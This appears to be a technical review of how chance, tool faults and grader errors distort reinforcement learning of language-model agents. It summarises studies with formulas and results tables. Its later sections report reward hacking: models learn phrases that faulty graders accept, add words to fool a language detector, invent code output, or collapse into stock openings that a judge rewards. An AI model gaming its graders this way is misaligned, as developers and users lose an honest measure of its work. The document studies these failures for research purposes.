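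Reducing the noise in comparisons between attempts can make the update noisier. *Luck Is Not Skill* proves this with an agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability. One always succeeds and the other always fails, but the grader wrongly fails 10% of successes. When the attempts in a group of eight share the grader's errors, the variance of the difference between two scores falls by 9%, from 0.495 to 0.450, but the variance of the update becomes 2.2 times as large.

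With separate errors, a typical group loses one success or none, and most of its update survives. With a shared error, one group in ten loses its whole update and the other nine lose nothing. The average update is the same, but it now comes in an all-or-nothing form. For this kind of grader error, sharing makes updates less noisy only if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2<\frac1{G^2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i r_i\,\|S_i-\bar S\|^2$$

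Here $g$ is the group's update without grader errors, $G$ is the group size, $r_i$ is attempt $i$'s true score, $S_i$ is the gradient of its log-probability, and $\bar S$ is the group's average gradient. Sharing helps when the gradients of successful attempts point in very different directions, and hurts when they point the same way. In the two-action example, the left side is 0.050 and the right side is 0.014.

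A language model's attempts are much more varied. At eight saved stages of the back-office agent's training, the left side was about a fifth to a quarter of the right. Sharing lowered the variance of the updates by 21–30% under grader errors and by 40–63% under tool faults. So the counterexample doesn't describe this agent, but the modest results in the table show that updates can be much less noisy without making learning much faster.

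### Throwing out ruined attempts

Most developers can't reproduce the same outage eight times, but they can drop the attempts it ruined. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on a model for reasoning and coding, describes excluding the model's output from training whenever the sandbox fails. *GLM-5* (2026) describes recording why each attempt failed and removing those that failed because of the environment. If more than half of the attempts in a group remain, the developers fill the gaps with copies of them; otherwise they drop the whole group.

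Developers need to drop a crashed attempt before they compute the group's average. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, three fail and one crashes. If the crash is counted as a zero, the average is 0.5 and each success gets 0.5 in credit, the amount by which it beats the average. Without the crash, the average rises to 0.57 and the credit falls to 0.43. Removing the crashed attempt from the update but leaving its score in the average would still distort the credit given to the other attempts.

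Dropping crashes works if they are unrelated to what the agent did. If the agent caused them, it removes a penalty that the agent deserved. Suppose one plan sends fifty searches at once, which often crashes the service, and another sends only a few:

| Plan | Crashes | Success when nothing crashes | Success over all attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifty searches at once | 50% | 90% | 45% |
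| A few searches | 5% | 80% | 76% |

If crashes count as failures, training favours the second plan. If developers discard them, the first plan appears to succeed 90% of the time and the second 80%, so training favours the first plan even though it fails more than half the time. More attempts would not help, because the estimates would settle on these wrong figures.

Some filters remove failures that are clearly the agent's. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) describes a principle of "filtering over attribution", which means discarding doubtful attempts instead of working out what caused the failure. Its filters remove attempts affected by faults in the environment, but also attempts with badly formatted output and failures that ran for too many turns. *ClawGym II* describes discarding attempts whose record of model calls splits into too many branches, which is usually a sign of repeated or failed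 generation. These filters may keep training stable, but the agent receives no penalty for the discarded failures, so it can't learn from them.

Pu and colleagues try to separate failures caused by the agent from failures caused by the server. An attempt scores 0 if the agent writes an infinite loop or uses up its own memory. They drop an attempt only when the server reports the fault as its own, for example when another attempt on the same machine used up the memory. They acknowledge that these reports can be wrong. A crash that the agent caused may be dropped, which makes the agent's results look better than they should, or the agent may get a 0 for a server fault.

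Repairing the environment avoids this problem. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, nearly full disks slowed the sandboxes so much that timeouts spoiled 6–7% of attempts. Incorrect system settings corrupted the grading of another 6–7%. After the repairs, each figure fell below 1%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

Developers may not want to remove every tool fault from training, however. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, agents trained without tool faults succeeded on 56.4% of tasks when faults appeared in the final test, compared with 61.8% for agents trained with separate faults. An agent can learn to retry a failed call only if some calls fail during training and those attempts stay in the data.

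The most direct test of a filter would be to retrain the agent with every discarded attempt scored as a failure. Pu and colleagues propose this experiment but have not run it, and they did not record how many attempts their filter removed.

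## When does chance leave a lasting wrong lesson?

Luck averages out only if bad results stay in the average and the agent keeps collecting new results. Some training methods break one of these conditions, and others average the wrong quantity. More data of the same kind then makes the agent's estimate settle more precisely on a wrong value.

### Learning only from successes

Some developers discard the attempts that a fault ruined, but a common training method, *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, discards every failed attempt. A model attempts many tasks, and developers train a model to imitate only the attempts that succeeded. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a standard method for language-model agents. In *Marathoner* (2026), for example, the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks with three different agent programs. The developers then trained another model on the 40,820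 attempts that passed every unit test.

A related method, Decision Transformer, keeps all the attempts but labels each with its return. Developers then ask the trained policy for a high return, and it takes the action that usually came before high returns.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how both approaches go wrong when chance affects the result. In their example, an agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and two gambles that lose on average. One gamble pays 1 half the time and costs 6 the other half, for an average of −2.5. If the recorded attempts include each of the three actions equally often, two-thirds of those that earned exactly 1 took the sure reward and one-third took this gamble. A policy that imitates them earns on average

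$$\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

although it could have had 1 every time. The selected attempts contain no losses, so in this data the gamble always pays.

Their theorem gives the exact condition for avoiding the problem. Let $I(\tau)$ be the result of an attempt and $z$ the result the developers want. A policy that imitates the attempts with result $z$ reliably achieves $z$ if and only if

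$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,I(\tau)=z)$$

The left side is the probability of each response from the environment across all the attempts, and the right side is its probability in the selected ones. In the gambling example, the gamble loses half the time on the left and never on the right. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a policy that remembers the whole attempt. (An earlier version of the proof left out the need for memory.)

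The condition always holds in a deterministic environment, where repeating the actions of a successful attempt repeats the success. Most standard tests of these methods use simulated robots and Atari games, which are nearly deterministic, so they rarely expose the problem.

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces each attempt's return with the average return of similar attempts. A neural network first sorts the attempts into clusters. It is trained to form clusters that help to predict the agent's actions but not how the environment will respond. ESPER then trains a policy, using each cluster's average return as the label for its attempts. If one cluster contains every attempt that took the losing gamble, each gets the label −2.5, including the ones that won. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019) had already suggested using expected rewards as labels in environments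 with chance events.

They tested ESPER on three tasks where the best possible average is 1:

| Task | Imitation by actual return | CQL | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four opponent played perfectly, except that it failed to block the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half of the training data came from a player that gambled on this mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, Paster and colleagues report that the return-based method's best average in Connect Four was only 0.2, so the 0.80 is doubtful. In 2048, increasing the data twentyfold, to five million frames, didn't help the return-based method. One weakness of ESPER is that it needs a good model of how the environment responds.

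CQL, or conservative Q-learning, estimates the value of each action from both successes and failures, so the selection problem doesn't affect it. It still did worse than ESPER on both games. PPO and GRPO also avoid the problem, because their updates use failures.

The damage to an agent trained on filtered successes depends on how random the environment is. It is probably small for tasks such as *Marathoner*'s, where the same commands usually produce the same test results. It is larger for the booking agent, which checks the baggage allowance in half of its attempts but in two-thirds of its successful ones. Imitating the successful attempts raises its success rate from 60% to 67%, while always checking would raise it to 80%. Filtering ten times as many attempts by the original policy would not help, because the agent would still have checked in about two-thirds of the successful ones.

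Running the new policy and filtering again does help. Checking succeeds twice as often as guessing, so each round doubles the odds of checking, from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1. After seven rounds, the agent checks more than 99% of the time. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that a similar method, which weights attempts by their return, eventually reaches the best policy. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a corresponding proof for repeated imitation of successes. The 2021 proof assumes that the policy can represent any set of choices exactly, which a real neural network can't.

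Repetition doesn't correct the error in every method of this kind. Upside-down reinforcement learning treats each attempt as a successful example of reaching wherever it ended up. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with two goals and two actions. Each action reaches its own goal 60% of the time and the other goal 40% of the time. Among the attempts that end at goal A, 60% took action A, so the policy learns to take action A only 60% of the time when asked for goal A. It then succeeds 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always taking action A would succeed 60% of the time. Another round gives the same result because the data mixes attempts that aimed at both goals, and even the best policy falls to 52% after one round.

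### Giving up too early

An agent that takes every result into account can still end up with a wrong belief if early results determine what it tries next. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

Suppose one option gives +3 or −1 with equal probability, an average of +1, and another always gives 0. A learner starts with the risky option and switches permanently to the sure 0 if its total ever falls below zero. Half of all such learners lose on the first try and never find out that the option they gave up was better. Another 4% win at first but give up later. (The probability $q$ of ever giving up solves $q=\tfrac12+\tfrac12q^4$, because after a first win the total has to fall by four.) By contrast, a learner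 who is lucky at first with a bad option keeps choosing it, and further results correct the mistake.

The effect also occurs when learners sample less after bad results without giving up completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of a learner who observes two results from an option with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, the learner collects ten more results, and otherwise only one more. Across learners, the final average has a mean of −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with a negative figure. This is because ten more results shrink a first average of +1 to about +0.17 on average, while one more result shrinks −1 only to −0.67. Denrell also proved that Bayesian learners, who allow for the number of results, have correct beliefs on average. But when the results and the prior follow normal distributions,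 most of these learners still underestimate the option. The bias fades if sampling continues.

*Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of research on the subject, cites a study of managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks. These managers held less debt and invested less. That fits the theory, but a bad experience could also make someone more cautious without affecting what they sample.

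Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO and PPO generate their own data, so they face a milder version of the problem. Their updates rarely reduce an action's probability to exactly zero, but they can make recovery very slow. If $p$ is the probability that the booking agent checks the allowance, the average push on the log-odds of checking is

$$p(1-p)\,(0.8-0.4)$$

The push is 0.1 when the agent checks half the time. If early bad luck drives $p$ down to 1%, the push falls to 0.004, and only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain any checks. Thousands more attempts by this policy would mostly add information about guessing.

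Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, because learners keep trying options that did badly at first. But they also stay longer with options that really are bad. Smaller training steps and penalties for drifting from the original model involve the same trade-off. When a method such as CQL learns from a fixed collection of attempts, early results can't change which attempts it learns from later.

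### Rewarding a guess when the answer is a probability

Suppose a customer asks an agent whether a flight will leave on time, and the true probability is 70%. If the agent scores 1 for a correct yes or no and 0 for a wrong one, it does best by always answering yes. That works for a customer who only needs a yes or no, but if the customer wants to know how risky a tight connection is, the reward gives the agent no reason to state 70% rather than 100%.

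A *scoring rule* gives a score to a stated probability $q$ once the event has happened ($a=1$) or not ($a=0$). It is *proper* if stating the true probability $p$ gives the best average score. The Brier score is the squared error $(q-a)^2$. Used as a reward, with a minus sign, it averages

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-(q-a)^2\big]=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

which is highest when $q=p$. The absolute error looks similar but isn't proper. These are the average rewards for the flight with a 70% chance of leaving on time:

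| Stated probability | 1 for the right side of 50% | Minus absolute error | Minus Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.70 | −0.46 | −0.22 | −0.63 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.70 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −∞ |

The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper. Absolute error, however, rewards a forecaster for claiming certainty.

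Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a proper rule to train a model that gives both an answer and its confidence. Their reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct, given with honest confidence, earns $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average, so the model does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score would not work here. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the approach works with any proper rule whose scores are bounded.

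The study trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. To measure *calibration error*, it grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
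| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness alone reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA but increased it on the other tests. After this training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Adding the Brier score lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. A separate model trained to predict whether each answer was correct did nearly as well, with calibration errors of 0.07 and 0.24, but this approach requires running two models.

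A simpler reward works when a model chooses from a fixed list of options. In *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), the model samples an option from its own probabilities and receives a reward of $c-p$, where $c$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it's wrong, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A choice made with 90% probability therefore earns 0.1 if it's right and loses 0.9 if it's wrong. The average policy gradient is half the gradient that would improve the Brier score, so the model can learn calibrated probabilities even if it only finds out whether the chosen option was right.

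The problem with right-or-wrong scoring is in the reward, so changing from GRPO to PPO or RLOO doesn't solve it.

### How dividing the scores creates overconfidence

A proper scoring rule can still produce badly calibrated forecasts if the training algorithm distorts the average. GRPO does this when it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group consists of two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The event happens only once, so both forecasts face the same outcome. With the Brier score as the reward, the results are:

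| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for saying 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for saying 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of saying 90%, not divided | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of saying 90%, divided | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The 90% forecast usually wins by a little and sometimes loses by a lot. Undivided advantages preserve the sizes of these wins and losses, so on average the update discourages overconfidence. Dividing the advantages makes every win and loss count the same. Because the overconfident forecast wins 70% of the time, the update then encourages overconfidence on average.

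Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, analysed the general case, using the logarithmic score. For a large group, the average divided advantage of a forecast is approximately

$$\frac{p\,(r_1-\mu_1)}{\sigma_1}+\frac{(1-p)(r_0-\mu_0)}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $r_1$ is the forecast's reward if the event happens, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards in that case. The symbols with a 0 are the same quantities if it doesn't happen. As the forecasts concentrate above 50%, $\sigma_0$ becomes larger than $\sigma_1$, so the penalty for overconfidence gets less weight. The forecasts then become more extreme, which makes the imbalance worse. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the average stays proportional to the true advantage, so this bias disappears.

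The first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability that the answer was yes. GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. In the next test, Qwen3-4B was trained on results from laboratory experiments to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
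| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy was almost the same for all four, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with real events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the betting site Polymarket, with the Brier score as the reward. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Extreme forecasts can be right, but this model gave a probability of 0 to events that were merely unlikely.

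Removing the division caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or break into fragments, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text. With these penalties and about 110,000 training questions, the version without the division reached a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the model before training and 0.043 for Polymarket's prices. They showed the model each question only once, because with repeated passes it began to memorise how events had turned out.

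Developers still combine GRPO with the Brier score. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training agents this way to forecast live events, and reports that their forecasts improved over successive days.

The distortion arises because all the forecasts in a group share one outcome. If attempts score 0 or 1 and chance affects each one independently, as in most ordinary GRPO training, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores changes the size of the average update for a task but not its direction.

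### Profits as a reward

The result of an investment decision is easy to check but depends heavily on luck. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of forecasting agents, Xu et al. (2026) warn that rewarding a model on a single outcome can teach it to write reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, tried to solve this by checking the reasoning as well as the profit. They trained Qwen3-8B to pick Chinese shares from daily news summaries. The market reward $r$ was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus the market index's return and trading costs. A second language model gave each answer a consistency score $s$ between 0 and 1, the average of three judgements: whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the evidence supports the decision. A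 search step first cut that model's input from about 30,000 tokens to 10,000.

They tried two ways of combining the scores. One simply adds them, as $r+2s$. The other scales the return:

$$R=\begin{cases}r\,(0.5+s)&\text{if } r>0\\ r\,(2-s)&\text{if } r\le0\end{cases}$$

A 4% gain counts as 6% if the reasoning is perfectly consistent and 2% if it is completely inconsistent. A 4% loss counts as 4% if the reasoning is perfectly consistent and 8% if it is completely inconsistent. Multiplying the return $r$ by the consistency score $s$ would instead let the model shrink its losses by reasoning inconsistently. When Sun and colleagues tried that, the consistency score averaged 0.71 on profitable decisions and 0.58 on losing ones.

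They trained on July 2024 to June 2025 and tested on the following four months, in China and also in the United States, where the model had had no training:

| Model | Return, China | Return, US | Consistency, China | Consistency, US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market index | 17.9% | 10.4% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 32.6% | 16.9% | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Trained on return only | 37.6% | 12.6% | 0.44 | 0.66 |
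| Trained on return plus consistency | 39.4% | 11.4% | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Trained on scaled return | 37.8% | 15.3% | 0.97 | 0.78 |

Training on returns alone raised profits in China, but consistency collapsed. Both combined rewards prevented the collapse, which is useful if people need to rely on the explanations. However, the consistency score was part of those rewards, so its rise is unsurprising.

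The evidence that the method separates skill from luck is weaker. In China, scaling the return earned almost exactly the same profit as ignoring the reasoning. In the US it earned 2.7 points more, but the standard deviation across its training runs was 4.3 points, and the untrained model earned more than any of the trained versions. The judge can check whether a decision fits the news, but not whether decisions of that kind make money, so a lucky profit with a convincing explanation gets extra credit.

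The scaling also rewards risk-taking when the reasoning is consistent. With $s=1$, an even chance of gaining or losing 4% has an average return of zero but an average reward of (6 − 4) / 2 = +1%. This didn't visibly add risk in the Chinese test, where the largest fall in the portfolio's value was about 12% under both combined rewards. *Trade-R1* also keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which could hide rare large losses just as it hides the penalty for an overconfident forecast.

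Sun and colleagues paired each day's news with 15 investment styles, such as looking for high dividends, and sampled eight answers for each. That gives 120 answers a day, but all for the same market. A year has about 240 trading days, or only 24 separate ten-day periods. If one group of shares happened to do well that year, generating more answers for the same days would only strengthen the model's preference for it.

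## What happens when the grader makes mistakes?

A grader's mistakes produce undeserved failures and successes even when nothing goes wrong in the environment. A *false negative* is a good attempt that the grader rejects, and a *false positive* is a bad attempt that it accepts. One number combines the two error rates:

$$J=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{good})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{bad})$$

A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1, and a coin toss has a $J$ of 0. $J$ is negative if the grader accepts bad attempts more often than good ones. A program that accepts 90% of correct bookings and 20% of wrong ones has a $J$ of $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. Correct bookings then score 0.7 higher than wrong ones on average, so training has a smaller difference to learn from than the 1 a perfect grader would give.

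### The direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what $J$ does to training with GRPO. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a bad answer to a certain task, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the grader's scores. On average, the advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by $J/\sigma$. The push on the log-odds of a bad answer is this gap times $p(1-p)$, just as it was for the choice between checking the baggage allowance and guessing. Converting log-odds back into a probability multiplies the push by $p(1-p)$ again, which gives

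$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is positive, bad answers become rarer. If it is zero, the average push is zero. If it is negative, training makes bad answers more common, and more training makes the policy worse.

With the booking grader above and a policy that fails 60% of the time, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.40, compared with 2.04 for a perfect grader. The policy therefore learns about 69% as fast as it would with a perfect grader.

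Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the unit tests' verdicts at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. These are the averages of five runs for each setting:

| $J$ | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
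| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction changed where the equation predicts. At the same $J$, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and the equation suggests why. At the start, about 87% of the model's programs are bad. A grader that accepts most of them hides the few real successes among many false ones, which makes $\sigma$ large. $J/\sigma$ is 0.68 for that grader, against 1.55 for one whose only mistake is rejecting good programs. Rad and colleagues used groups of eight, where the difference is smaller because the second grader often rejects all eight programs, which produces no update. If every problem had the same success rate, learning would start about 1.25 times as fast with false negatives as with false positives.

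According to the equation, this order reverses late in training, when nearly all answers are good and false negatives are the main source of noise. None of these runs came close to that stage.

### Does noise change only the speed?

Rad and colleagues argue that as long as $J$ is positive, random errors change how fast the model learns but not how good it eventually becomes. Their experiments can't confirm this because the runs stopped after 1,410 updates, when the models trained on noisy scores were still behind.

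The theory also predicts a lasting loss in performance if training includes a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty pulls the policy back while the rewards push it forward, and the two balance at a point that depends on $J$, so a noisier grader leaves the model worse however long training lasts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues with such a penalty and a fixed training length. Random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model, although the unusual choice to train without clipping may explain part of the loss.

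Some models can learn even when many rewards are wrong. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the reward for every attempt at a randomly chosen 40% of the questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. Training failed at 50%, where $J$ is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed the rewards for only 30% of questions, even though $J$ was still 0.4 and the equation predicts that learning would only slow down.

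Reversing all the scores in a group does limited damage because it keeps the comparison between attempts and changes only its direction. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows that when a fraction $f$ of groups is reversed, the average GRPO advantage shrinks to $1-2f$ times its true size. The paper tested this by training Qwen3-8B on basic Python problems. With up to 20% of groups reversed, scores late in training stayed within one point of those from training without grading errors. At 30%, they fell by about two points. The true losses could be larger, because the study used only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting.

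Grading errors did more harm when they affected individual attempts than when they affected whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for 10% of attempts separately, the model's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing them for 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Separate reversals reward some wrong answers ahead of right ones in the same group. This counts against Lv and colleagues' argument that such reversals hardly matter because they only make correct rewards sparser. The new evidence comes from only two runs on this model, though it fits the small gain from shared grader errors in the paired-attempts study.

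### Learning from a coin toss

A grader that ignores the answer has a $J$ of zero, so an agent should learn nothing from its scores. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that random rewards nevertheless raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

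Shao and colleagues blamed clipping, which limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. Random rewards push a token up and down equally often, but the limit affects rare and common tokens differently. With a 20% limit, a token at 10% probability gets no further upward push once it reaches 12%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Training therefore strengthens what the model already tends to do, which for this model included reasoning in the style of computer code.

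A second explanation is that the model had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that random rewards helped the Qwen model on MATH-500 but not Llama. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama could do so for 3.8%. On a new, uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The paper also notes that the prompt format lowered the untrained model's score, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from the model getting used to the format.

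*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is, and it trained Qwen on questions presumed to be new to the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, it also found gains in other model families. But Qwen may still have memorised the test questions, so contamination could explain part of its result.

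More recent evidence suggests that the prompt brings out abilities in the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards in which strings of random tokens replaced the mathematics questions. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. On this account, the instruction elicits useful behaviour and some of the random updates reinforce it.

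These explanations are compatible, and researchers have not yet settled how much each contributes. But a higher score after training doesn't prove that the grader supplied useful information. The same doubt applies to part of Lv and colleagues' result. When they rewarded common reasoning phrases without checking any answers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.21% on MATH-500 before its answers became too long to finish. Yet the same model failed to learn when its rewards were fully random, so the gain from coin-toss rewards doesn't extend even to every Qwen model.

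### Mistakes the agent can learn to cause

The chance of a random grading error depends only on whether the attempt is good or bad. *Systematic* errors depend on some other feature of the attempt, such as its format or wording, which an agent can learn to produce or avoid.

Suppose a grader judges bookings perfectly, except that it accepts any conversation containing a certain phrase. If a fraction $f$ of wrong attempts contain the phrase, $J$ is $1-f$. When $f$ is 10%, $J$ is 0.9 and the equation predicts fast learning. But an agent that succeeds 20% of the time starts with an average score of 0.28, because the grader also accepts a tenth of its failures. The agent can raise that average to 1 by always using the phrase, so training makes the phrase more common and $J$ falls. Once every attempt contains the phrase, $J$ is zero and every attempt scores 1, so booking correctly earns no extra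 reward.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of grader errors using addition and subtraction problems with long decimals. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which solved roughly 20% of the problems at the start and 90% after training with a perfect grader. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did systematic false negatives. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The OLMo model kept using English but added repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

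Systematic false positives did lasting damage. A grader that accepted roughly correct answers was accepting nearly every answer by about the fiftieth update, and progress stalled. Two other graders each accepted any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for one word and 0.6% for the other, compared with 85.6% for a perfect grader.

The habits that came with each word explain the difference. The less damaging word usually accompanied ordinary worked solutions, most of them correct. The other led the model to write computer code and then invent the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a feature $t$:

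$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the feature, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage answer $y$ would receive from a perfect grader. Across many short word sequences, training tended to collapse when the feature was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage. Common features with a positive conditional advantage tended to stall progress. Rare features with a negative conditional advantage usually died out, because they seldom received the false reward and correct answers outcompeted them.

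The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much its mistakes harmed training. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a grader that accepted approximate answers on only one side of the true value made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. But it led to worse final results, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

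Using a perfect grader for one update in ten largely prevented stalling, but preventing collapse required using it for half of the updates. The model usually kept the rewarded feature and combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty grader then accepted everything, so the model learned only from the perfect grader's updates.

Similar failures occur with real graders. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted certain stock openings in place of an answer. After training with this judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of one of these openings. With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. When Plesner and colleagues replaced unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.900 for the real tests. The scores given by the smaller judge rose while the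 model's true performance fell. However, each judge was used in only one training run.

### When tests let wrong programs through

Persistent false positives don't always lead to this kind of exploitation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 Python tasks in two ways. One used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate, stricter set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds.

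After 400 updates, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the stricter tests. Zhang then used the stricter tests to score the models on 292 new tasks. The models trained on the original tests scored 0.20 points lower than those trained on the stricter ones. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang had set in advance for calling the effect harmless. The weak tests made training look more successful than it was, but they did little measurable damage to the models.

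Only some of the extra reward went to bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the stricter ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits, so a stricter grader can also produce false negatives.

The share of false positives did not grow during training. In the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. An agent can't exploit such varied errors with a single habit, as it could if the grader rewarded a particular word. The share did not grow in two other model families either. But all three models were small, so larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to exploit weak tests.

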